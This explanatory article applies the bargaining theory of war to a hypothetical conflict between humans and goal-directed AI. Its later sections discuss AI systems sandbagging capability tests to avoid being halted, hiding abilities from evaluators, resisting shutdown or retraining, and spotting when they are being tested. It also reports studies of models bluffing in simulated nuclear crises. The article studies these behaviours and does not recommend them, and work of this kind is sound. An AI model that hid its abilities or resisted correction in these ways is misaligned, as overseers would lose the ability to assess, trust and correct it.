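# Would AI and humanity fight or settle? Rationalist explanations of war applied to human–AI conflict

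## Why war between rational parties is a puzzle

The bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two parties want the same thing, such as territory or control of a government, and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting uses up lives, money and often part of what they are fighting over, so both would lose less by agreeing. The theory's central question is why they sometimes fight anyway. Political scientists developed it to explain wars between states, and later civil wars. More recently, a few philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to a hypothetical conflict between human institutions and AI systems that have their own goals and the means to fight for them.

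Most conflicts do not end in war, so anyone who forecasts a war between humans and AI has to explain why this conflict would. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) points out that much writing about the dangers of AI skips this step. It moves straight from a clash of interests, in which the AI wants resources that humans hold, to a catastrophe in which the AI takes them. Goldstein still concludes that war is a serious risk, using the same theory that explains why peace is normal.

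### Fearon's question

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory the form that nearly everyone now uses. Fearon began from the fact that wars keep happening even though they are costly. One explanation is that leaders are irrational and misjudge or ignore the costs. Another is that leaders collect the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon thought both explanations important, but he set them aside to ask whether war could break out between parties that count the costs properly and bear those costs themselves.

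Such parties are unrealistic, but they are the hardest test for an explanation of war because they should be best able to avoid a ruinous fight. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, a lecture for students of international relations, concludes that if a cause of war affects even them, no amount of goodwill or mutual understanding would remove it. This matters for AI because we can't assume that very intelligent systems would be too sensible to fight. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies Fearon's question to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better, and argues that capability alone would not keep them out of destructive conflicts.

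Suppose two states fight over a province, and when the war ends one of them holds two-thirds of it. Both would have done better to draw that same line at the start and keep their soldiers and money. War is therefore inefficient *ex post*, or judged after the event. This is true for the winner as well as the loser, and for wars that do little damage as well as ruinous ones, unless one side enjoys fighting for its own sake. *Ex ante*, or before the event, neither side knows where the line will fall, so each can only compare a certain deal with an uncertain war. But both know they will lose soldiers and money by fighting. Fearon asked what prevents them from reaching an agreement beforehand that would avoid those losses.

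Fearon showed that under broad conditions there is always some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Many historians and political scientists had assumed that wars sometimes happen because each side would rather fight than accept anything the other could offer.

### The bargaining range

Two parties, A and B, dispute something of size 1. A settlement is a number x between 0 and 1, where A gets x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both positive and in the same units as the stake. This model of war is called a costly lottery. We assume for now that each side cares only about its average result.

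1. A's war payoff, what it expects from fighting after costs, is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or simply p − cA. A prefers any settlement with x > p − cA.
2. B's war payoff is 1 − p − cB. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than that, so 1 − x > 1 − p − cB.
3. Rearranged, B's condition is x < p + cB.
4. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever p − cA < x < p + cB.

The interval (p − cA, p + cB) is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal as long as fighting costs anything. (If one end falls below 0 or above 1, the range stops there, since nobody can get less than nothing or more than everything.) One settlement inside the range gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in their survey *Causes of War* that this is always better for both sides than war, because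 each gets what it would win on average without the costs of fighting.

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30. But any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In whole dollars, that includes every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Each person's share can fall anywhere between $30 and $70, a range of $40, because fighting would cost the two of them $40 in total.

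Both sides can gain from settling even when their odds and costs differ. In Slantchev's lecture, two states dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65 per cent chance of winning a war and B has a 35 per cent chance. Fighting would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion, so the expected value of war is $4.5 billion for A and $2.5 billion for B. These values add up to $7 billion, so a settlement leaves a surplus of $3 billion to share, equal to the total cost of the war. If they split the surplus evenly, A gets $6 billion and B gets $4 billion.

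The cost terms measure each party's losses from war relative to the value of the stake, so cA can be large even in a war that would kill few people, if A has little to gain by winning. A party with a great deal to lose from fighting has a low war payoff, so it will accept a smaller share in a settlement, and its opponent can demand more.

The basic argument leaves open how the parties divide the surplus. Fearon also analysed a version in which A can seize what it likes and B must then acquiesce or fight. If A knows B's war payoff, it takes everything up to p + cB, or $70 in the $100 example, and B, left with $30, has no reason to resist. The threat of war sets the terms even though no war occurs. Predicting peace between humans and AI would therefore tell us little about how well humans would fare under it.

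A wider bargaining range does not always make peace more likely. In one of the models that Baliga and Sjöström survey, each side can try to seize part of the stake irreversibly. If only one attempt succeeds, the other side concedes everything above its war payoff. If both succeed, the two sides are locked into incompatible demands and go to war. A more destructive war widens the range and lets a successful grab extract more, so more parties try it and the risk of war rises. The bargaining range therefore shows that an outcome better than war exists, but whether the parties reach it depends on how they bargain.

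### Two answers that leave the puzzle standing

Students of international relations have often explained war by anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that could make and enforce law. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with the idea, wrote that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon agreed that nothing does, but objected that this explains only why states are free to fight, not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off. The same objection applies to arguments about AI that rest on the claim that no court or police force could restrain a sufficiently powerful system. That may be true, but such a system still has a reason to get what it wants with as little loss to itself as possible.

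An expected net gain, the other familiar explanation for why a party goes to war, is not enough, because war must also be better for that party than the best deal on offer. In Slantchev's example, both states expect to profit from war, one by $4.5 billion and the other by $2.5 billion, but both should still prefer the six-to-four split. So anyone who argues that an AI would attack human institutions because it could expect to profit must also explain why humans could not, or would not, offer it terms it liked better.

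### When the range disappears, or cannot be used

Fearon's result needs three assumptions, and he thought none of them especially strong. Several of the accepted explanations of war apply when one of these assumptions fails.

The parties must recognise that there is one true probability that A would win, even if neither knows exactly what it is. If their estimates differ and both are optimistic, they may see no settlement that both would accept. If each person in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would hold out for $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that. This is how disagreement about relative power can explain war. Fearon argued that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from private information, facts about its own strength that one side knows and the other does not, together with some reason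 not to share them honestly. Private information about the cost of fighting can also prevent a settlement, even when both sides agree on the odds, because A then does not know how much it can demand before B fights.

The result also assumes that neither party likes risk, meaning that each values a guaranteed half of the stake at least as highly as an even chance of all or nothing. If both parties dislike risk, there are deals they would both prefer to war even if war did no damage and used no resources. A party that likes risk may refuse a share that matches its odds of winning because it wants the chance of getting everything. Fearon compared such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubted that there had been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

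Finally, the stake must be divisible. If only a few outcomes are possible, none may fall inside the range. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided between candidates. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a rational war, but found the explanation weak because parties can usually compensate each other with money, tie the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems, because drawing lots doesn't settle the dispute if the loser can still go to war over the result.

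Even when all three assumptions hold, secrets about the cost of fighting can lead to war, and so can commitment problems, which require no secrets. The parties can agree about the odds, dislike gambling and be bargaining over something as divisible as cash, and still fight because one of them would later gain by breaking the deal and nothing could stop it. In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both lived than face the other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to leave him alone, so anarchy does help explain the conflict in this case. Repeated dealings do not help, because a man who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate. Shifts in power over time can undermine promises in a similar way.

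Other writers have kept the core of this list and added to it. Clifton's version for AGIs includes miscoordination, in which each side commits in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible, and the rare case of a party so spiteful that it does not see conflict as a loss. The *Conflict* section of the AI Safety Book, a 2024 textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, lists power shifts, misrepresented information and indivisible issues as reasons why AI agents might fight each other or humans instead of negotiating. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that the model makes simplifying assumptions. It has exactly two parties, each acting as a single decision-maker, and one war settles everything in favour of the winner. Economists and political scientists have built models that relax each of these assumptions.

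### AI as a party to the bargain

Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems that have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are comparable to humanity in power.

Goldstein expects conflicting goals partly for commercial reasons. AI companies want systems that can do most economically valuable work with little supervision, and such systems have to pursue goals over long periods. The companies train these systems on rewards instead of writing the goals in directly. A reward can fail to capture what its designers meant, or the system can learn a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. Goldstein also argues from instrumental convergence that more power, autonomy and resources would help an AI achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, and humans want those things too. This last argument establishes only that the two sides would be rivals, which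 in Fearon's reasoning is the starting point for bargaining.

Strategic reasoning means anticipating what other agents will decide and planning accordingly. Goldstein breaks it down into planning, deception, understanding other agents' beliefs and awareness of one's own situation, and cites evidence of several of these in models from 2024 and earlier. This condition matters because a party that cannot tell what its opponent would accept cannot find the bargaining range.

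The model is useful when AI and humanity have comparable power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger. Goldstein thinks dramatically stronger ones would make strategic models pointless, just as nobody needs game theory to explain what happens when a person steps on an ant-hill. He is interested in the wide range between these extremes, where an AI could mount cyberattacks, drone attacks or biological terrorism but could not count on winning.

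Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that a party fights to achieve some goal. Besides conflicts between states, this includes a civil war inside a country where AI systems live under human rule, or a guerrilla campaign by loosely coordinated systems. The AI side might be a single agent, many copies of one agent, or something like a government. The definition excludes accidents, one-off acts of sabotage, and a slow loss of human influence through peaceful competition.

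His version of the bargaining model handles the costs of war differently from Fearon's. War destroys a fraction d of the disputed resources, and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Neither will accept less than war is worth to them, so A's share must be at least p(1 − d) and at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Any share between those limits is better for both than war. (The preprint misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's smallest acceptable share.) With even odds (p = 0.5) and a fifth of the resources destroyed by war (d = 0.2), A's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

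The range is always d wide, so here too its width equals what the war would destroy. Goldstein's model is a special case of Fearon's in which A's cost is pd and B's is (1 − p)d. A side that is nearly sure to lose therefore loses almost nothing by fighting, because the only cost is damage to a prize it was not going to win. This understates what war would do to humans, who would lose lives as well as resources. Fearon's model can include those deaths because it has a separate cost term for each side. If A is the AI and B is humanity, the deaths that humans fear go into cB and raise p + cB, the largest share that humans would concede to avoid a war. The prospect of heavy human losses thus widens the range of possible settlements, but only by adding ones that are worse for humans.

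Goldstein's model also includes the status quo, the share q that A already holds. A would rather fight than keep q whenever p(1 − d) exceeds q. Suppose the AI side holds 0.3 but could expect 0.4 from fighting. It then has reason to threaten war, and humans have reason to raise its share to something like 0.45, which leaves them 0.55 instead of the 0.4 they could expect from fighting. AI systems that hold nothing start from q = 0. On Goldstein's version of the costs, any chance of victory would then make them prefer war to the status quo, and humans would have to give something up to keep the peace. On Fearon's version, that follows only if the AI's chance of winning is larger than its own cost of fighting. How much an AI would lose in a failed rebellion therefore matters a good deal, but neither model includes an estimate of it.

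This argument assumes, but does not show, that there will be AI systems with goals of their own. Goldstein's reasons for expecting them come from research on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend. Someone who rejects those reasons can accept the whole bargaining argument without worrying about a war. The theory does not require AI to be conscious or to want things as people do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a formal study of bargaining between humans and AI, needs only that an AI's behaviour looks like the pursuit of goals and that humans might not share those goals. The model treats the degree to which humans share them as a variable, and with perfect alignment there is no conflict to bargain over. Mohseni adds that if AI stays a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the bargaining is whoever controls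 it.

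## Private information and reasons to mislead

A side that does not know what its opponent would fight over may demand too much and start a war that neither wanted. Historians have explained many wars this way. On one common account, German leaders in 1914 misjudged whether Russia and Britain would fight. But Fearon pointed out that talking is an obvious remedy for ignorance. German leaders could have asked what Russia and Britain would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and they might have avoided the war if they could have believed the answers. Both sides lose by fighting, so both would gain by sharing what they know. To explain why they fight anyway, we need to know what stops them from telling the truth or believing each other.

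Fearon argued that a party with private information often has an incentive to misrepresent it. The party can get a better deal or a safer position by giving a false impression of its strength or willingness to fight.

### When a demand is worth the risk

Suppose A and B dispute something of size 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, and both know this. War would cost A 0.1. It would cost B either 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. We call B resolute if its cost is 0.1 and reluctant if it is 0.4. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

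1. A resolute B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.6.
2. A reluctant B expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.9.
3. If A demands 0.6, B accepts whatever its type, and A gets 0.6 for certain.
4. If A demands 0.9, a reluctant B accepts and A gets 0.9. A resolute B fights, and A gets its war payoff of 0.4. If B is reluctant with probability h, A expects 0.9h + 0.4(1 − h), or 0.4 + 0.5h.
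5. This is more than 0.6 whenever h is above 0.4.

If A thinks B is equally likely to be resolute or reluctant, it expects 0.65 from the larger demand and should make it, despite the even chance of war. Political scientists call this the risk–return trade-off. If B turns out to be resolute, war follows even though A reasoned well. If A had known B was resolute, it would have asked for 0.6 and got it, instead of the 0.4 that war is worth to it. B would have been no worse off, since it gets 0.4 either way.

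Fearon proved a more general version in which B's cost can take any value in a range. When A raises its demand slightly, it gains a little if B still accepts, but it gets only its war payoff if the increase leads B to fight. A's best demand balances that gain against that risk, so A accepts a higher chance of war when war would cost it less. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If war costs A 0.1, its best demand is 0.7, and the chance of war is 40 per cent. If war costs A 0.3, its best demand falls to 0.6 and the chance of war to 20 per cent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, A takes no risk of war.

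Either humans or an AI could be in A's position. Humans might insist that an AI accept retraining or shutdown without knowing how hard it would resist. An AI might demand computing power or legal protection without knowing how much humans would sacrifice to refuse.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

B could try to prevent the war by announcing whether it is resolute. But both types of B want A to make the smaller demand, which leaves them 0.4 instead of 0.1. If A lowered its demand whenever B claimed to be resolute, a reluctant B would make the same claim, and A would learn nothing. Game theorists call statements that don't directly affect either side's payoff cheap talk. Fearon proved that cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war in any equilibrium (a stable combination of strategies and beliefs) where A does not choose its demand at random. He suspected that A would never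 choose at random, but had no proof.

The July 1914 crisis illustrates this. On 21 July the Russian Foreign Minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The German Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. The German Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how strongly he was backing Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British Foreign Secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

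Cheap talk can sometimes be useful. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation for honesty. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, modelled crises with two issues at stake instead of one, and found that cheap talk could then greatly change what the other side believed and did. Humans and AI systems would probably disagree about several things at once, such as resources, supervision and changes to the AI's goals, so Fearon's result may be too pessimistic here.

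A resolute B can also do something that a reluctant B would not, such as mobilising troops or making a public threat that its leaders would suffer for abandoning. The action has to be expensive or dangerous, or a reluctant B would take it too. Actions that create a real danger of war work well as signals, because a resolute side is less afraid of war. A rational party may therefore deliberately risk war to prove that it would fight, and Fearon concluded that costly signals can increase the overall risk of war.

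Even a signal that reveals the truth may not prevent war. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) studies public commitments in a model where the parties can divide the stake in any proportion. A resolute side can prove its resolve by publicly committing to a share so large that a reluctant side would not dare commit to it. But in the model this share is always more than the opponent is willing to concede, so the two sides go to war even though the opponent has learned that it faces a resolute side.

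They also found that a more moderate commitment can prevent war without revealing anything. In the example above, suppose both types of B publicly promise never to accept less than 0.3, and the penalty for breaking the promise would be so large that even a reluctant B would rather fight. A's larger demand falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so it is worth making only if the probability that B is reluctant is above two-thirds, rather than above 0.4 as before. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, it now has too little to gain from gambling on the larger demand, so it asks for 0.6 and there is no war.

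It is hard to think of a costly signal that an AI could send safely. To prove that it would resist shutdown, an AI would have to do something that a compliant AI would not, such as disabling a safeguard, and humans would probably respond by trying to shut it down at once. Humans, by contrast, might need to convince an AI that they would *not* use their power against it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of rivalry between states over powerful AI, adapts Fearon's signalling games to a similar problem, in which a state that expects a decisive advantage tries to show its rival that it would hold back. The signals it considers include promises that the state would suffer for breaking and losses that it accepts in advance.

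### What humans and AI could hide from each other

Humans bargaining with an AI would want to know what it can do, what it wants, and how far it would go to resist them. They learn about its abilities mostly by testing it, and the AI can change the results by choosing how hard to try. Its goals are harder to learn, because it can give the answers its developers hope to hear. Its willingness to resist may not show until someone tries to stop it. Researchers hope to eventually learn some of these facts by examining a model's internal workings.

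An AI would be unsure about humans too. A company might threaten to shut down any system that misbehaves, but hesitate if that system earns most of the company's revenue. It might promise to keep a cooperative system running and then replace it with a newer model. The company can make either statement without meaning it. Researchers also test models by telling them false things, such as that a high score will lead to the loss of an ability. This may be the only way to learn how a model would behave, but it gives an AI a reason to doubt even a sincere promise.

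Humans have one advantage that states lack, because they can run many identical copies of an AI through the same test, change a single detail, and compare the results.

### Looking strong and looking weak

In most bargaining models, a party gains by looking strong, because its opponent then concedes more. But Fearon noted that a party may also hide its strength if revealing it would leave the party vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

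In 1950, UN forces under American command were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them. Displaying its army openly might have deterred them, but China instead moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea in secret. Troops who had to march by day had orders to freeze when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who did not. American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. They launched an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack shattered it.

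Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) explains this behaviour with a model of two sides, A and B. A is either strong or weak and makes a demand. If B refuses, they fight, but B can first spend resources to mobilise more forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong A. A strong A therefore wants B to think it is strong during bargaining, but weak if they are going to fight.

Suppose mobilising lowers B's payoff by 0.15. It reduces a strong A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, but a weak A's chance only from 0.4 to 0.35. B should mobilise only if it thinks the probability that A is strong is above 0.4. Suppose B initially puts that probability at 0.5, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. In the equilibrium that Slantchev describes, a strong A can reveal its strength by demanding 0.75, and B then mobilises and fights about a quarter of the time. Or it can demand 0.66, as a weak A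 would, which B always accepts. Both demands give a strong A the same average payoff, and it chooses the smaller one two-thirds of the time. B knows that a strong A may be pretending to be weak, so the smaller demand lowers B's estimate that A is strong only to 0.4, just low enough for B not to mobilise.

With other numbers, a strong A would rather surprise an unprepared B than receive the smaller share, so it hopes B will refuse. In all these cases, B cannot conclude that A is weak just because A has not shown its strength. Feigned weakness is more common when B thinks strong opponents are rare and when preparing takes a lot of resources. It is less common when preparing would help B so much that B prepares on slight suspicion.

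An AI under evaluation before its release would have more reason to look weak than strong. It is not yet bargaining for anything, and if evaluators find dangerous abilities, they are likely to restrict it, retrain it or fix the security holes it could exploit. But companies release systems because they are useful, so an AI that wanted to be released would do best to perform well on ordinary tasks and badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Exaggerating its strength might help it later, if it controlled something humans needed and could make demands. Slantchev's model also suggests a partial defence, which is for humans to take precautions whatever the tests show, so that an AI gains less by looking weak.

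### Mohseni's sandbagging result

Mohseni applies similar reasoning to sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a capability test. In this model an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it at some loss to itself. Evaluators catch a fraction η of the AIs that hide their ability, and then see how capable they are. Humans decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue, and the AI gains V if it continues.

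The result needs three conditions:

- Humans would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, because the expected harm if it is misaligned outweighs the expected benefit if it is aligned.
- Hiding costs the AI less than (1 − η)V, the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of not being caught.
- Highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans still do best to let an AI continue when it appears weak.

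Under these conditions, in every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all highly capable AIs hide their ability. Humans halt any AI that shows its ability, so it gets nothing. Hiding gives it a good chance of continuing, which is worth more to it than what it loses by hiding. Aligned AIs have this same incentive to hide, and they also expect to benefit humans if allowed to continue. Since aligned and misaligned AIs hide equally often, hiding is not evidence of misalignment.

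As an invented example, suppose letting an AI continue is worth 1 to humans if it is not highly capable, 4 if it is highly capable and aligned, and −16 if it is highly capable and misaligned. If 30 per cent of highly capable AIs are misaligned, continuing with one is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 16 = −2 on average, so humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If evaluators catch a fifth of the AIs that hide, hiding is worthwhile for an AI that gives up less than 80 per cent of V by doing so. Humans should still let apparently weak AIs continue as long as fewer than about 38 per cent of all AIs are highly capable. If 20 per cent are, one in six of the AIs that appear weak is highly capable, and humans get 0.48 on average instead of the 0.8 they would get if every AI were honest.

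The claim about aligned AIs depends on how the model defines alignment. In the model, an aligned AI cares about how well humans do, but it also values its continued existence as an end in itself, and it faces no greater penalty for deceiving its evaluators than a misaligned AI does. An AI that was unwilling to lie, or that left the decision about its own future to humans, would not fit this definition. If developers could train AIs like that, concealment might be a sign of misalignment after all.

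The first condition is partly under human control. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI only on its capability, because that rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do. If developers responded to a high score on a capability test by adding safeguards instead of halting the AI, it would gain less from scoring low.

### Evidence from tests of AI models

Language models can sandbag. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by two groups. Van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models to do badly on selected tests, and Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed strategically without being told to. It is less clear how readily models would do this to protect themselves.

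Researchers can check whether a model hides its abilities by giving it the same harmless test twice and telling it, on one occasion only, that it will not be deployed if it scores above some threshold. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a test of this design. Because both scores come from the same model, a lack of ability cannot explain a difference between them.

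*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar threat. Researchers warned models that scoring above 50 per cent would trigger "unlearning", the removal of an ability. The warning did not change the models' scores, but adversarial prompts written to provoke sandbagging lowered them. In 99.3 per cent of the sandbagging responses, the model's written reasoning mentioned protecting itself or its abilities. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were not just following instructions. But at least one of the successful prompts ordered the model not to exceed 10 per cent accuracy, which the plain warning did not do, so obedience may explain part of the effect. Models also did not always fail when they said they would. The researchers report a gap of 78 per cent between intention and performance for GPT-4o-mini,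 a small model from 2024, on a broad test of academic knowledge.

Evaluators might be able to detect sandbagging from a model's answers alone. Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to catch patients who fake memory problems. A patient who does not know the answers should do about as well as chance, so one who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models and found that, when told to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8 per cent of the time and option F 26.1 per cent. Evaluators could spot this in the pattern of answers, but could miss it if they looked only for scores below chance. More capable models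 could probably underperform in less obvious ways.

An AI could also hold back when humans rely on it for safety work, such as reviewing code or monitoring other systems. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies this by training models to scan code for security flaws and leave out the hard-to-find ones. Holding back on such work may be harder to catch than deliberately failing an exam, since the people checking the work usually have no list of correct answers. The AI would then have private information about the humans' own defences.

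To hide its abilities only when this is useful, an AI has to recognise when humans are testing it. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models deal with hazardous tasks in conversation and while controlling simulated robots, checked the models' visible reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Models appeared to do so in 19 per cent of episodes where they responded once and in 6 per cent of those where they controlled a robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for the researchers to judge.

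DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of those where it did not. The other two open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) also behaved more safely when they suspected a test. If suspicion caused the difference, tests make these models look safer than they are. But the tasks that made a model suspicious may also have had the most obvious dangers. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where it ought to refuse, but carried out the unsafe instruction.

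### Bluffing in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how models bluff when they represent rival states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

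Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini on only 50 per cent. Claude's average hides a large difference between mild and aggressive actions:

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

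Claude therefore mostly did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further than it had announced once it escalated. Its opponents could see this in the record of earlier turns but did not adapt.

GPT-5.2 showed how a reputation for restraint can mislead an opponent. In one game against Gemini with a fixed deadline, it acted cautiously for 18 turns. On the last of these, it signalled an action scored at 350 but took one scored at only 80. Gemini cited this habit of doing less than it said and predicted a conventional attack. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, scored at 725, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. This looks like feigned weakness, but Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned it or changed its behaviour as the deadline approached.

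Threats usually failed to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The design of the simulation makes some of these results harder to interpret. According to Payne's description, each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so a signal could build a reputation but could not serve as a warning on the same turn. The instructions also gave each leader a personality. One was cunning and known to be unpredictable, so a model that wrote about using unpredictability may have been playing its part. Payne replies that the models played both leaders and kept their distinctive styles, which suggests that the roles do not fully explain the models' behavior. But 21 games are too few to measure the differences between models precisely.

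Role-play of this kind can show that models can create a false impression, keep track of an opponent's beliefs and justify doing something other than what they announced, but not that they would mislead their own developers, because the models were representing fictional states and had nothing of their own to lose. To test that, researchers would need a model to believe that its own future depended on what it revealed, and it may not believe this if it suspects a test.

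## When each side overrates its chances

In the earlier example of a demand worth the risk, A and B agreed that each had an even chance of winning, but they sometimes fought because A did not know how much war would harm B. Two sides can also fail to settle because they disagree about their chances of winning. Under mutual optimism, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one, so at least one estimate is too high. This can happen even when only one side expects to win, as with estimates of 0.3 and 0.9.

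Two sides that are both slightly too optimistic can still settle, because the losses from fighting leave some room for error. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at a, B puts its own at b, and war would inflict losses of cA on A and cB on B.

1. A will accept only a settlement that gives it more than a − cA.
2. B will accept only one that gives it more than b − cB.
3. The stake has size 1, so a settlement can satisfy both only if (a − cA) + (b − cB) < 1.
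4. Rearranged, this is a + b − 1 < cA + cB.

No settlement is acceptable to both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning, a and b, add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war, cA + cB. If the sides agree about the odds, a + b is exactly 1 and the range of acceptable settlements has width cA + cB. Each percentage point by which a + b exceeds 1 makes the range one point narrower. If both sides are pessimistic, a + b is below 1 and the range is wider than cA + cB.

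Suppose an AI puts its chance of beating humans at 0.6, while humans put their chance of beating the AI at 0.9. War would do damage worth 0.1 of the stake to the AI and 0.2 to humans. The AI will therefore accept no less than 0.5 of the stake and humans no less than 0.7, so no division satisfies both. The two estimates add up to 0.5 more than one, and the damage totals only 0.3. If the AI put its chance at 0.3 instead, the excess would be 0.2, and any settlement that gave the AI between 0.2 and 0.3 of the stake would still prevent war.

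In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and a and b are the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning. The bargaining range disappears when (a + b)(1 − d) is more than 1. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.9, war would have to destroy more than a third of the resources for a deal to be possible.

### Whether rational parties can disagree about the odds

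The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known statement of this explanation in *The Causes of War* (1973): "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." In a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote, Blainey compared diplomats to merchants. Each nation has something like a buying price and a selling price for a concession, and sometimes the prices are too far apart for a sale.

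Blainey mostly blamed the disagreement on irrational moods, such as patriotic fervour, and on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon pointed out that this cannot explain war between rational parties. The complexity of war may also lead analysts with the same facts to different forecasts, but Fearon counted that as bounded rationality, a limit on how well people can reason, so strictly speaking it cannot explain such a war either. The remaining explanation for the disagreement was private information, meaning facts that only one side has.

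Fearon took the principle that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate from the game theorist John Harsanyi. The argument assumes a common prior, meaning that the agents would have assigned the same probabilities before either learned anything privately. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that such agents cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. This is because an opponent's confidence is evidence. If B is confident of winning and has seen facts that A has not, A should lower its estimate of its own chance of winning.

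In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay used this reasoning to argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational parties. They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to compare dice, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody pays anything.

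A naive Alice would play with a 4, because Bob is more likely to have a lower number than a higher one. But Bob would reason the same way, so he will play only if he has at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, so she should decline. Bob can work this out too, so both now need at least a 5. By the same argument, a 5 can at best tie, which leaves only a 6, and two players with sixes would pay the fee for a certain draw. So they never play, whatever their numbers are.

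Fey and Ramsay proved a general version for conflicts in which either side can avoid war by choosing a negotiated settlement and both can see that war is about to begin. If the two sides start from the same prior, war never happens in equilibrium. They also showed that the result still holds under some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as ignoring bad news. But it can fail if the two sides start from different priors.

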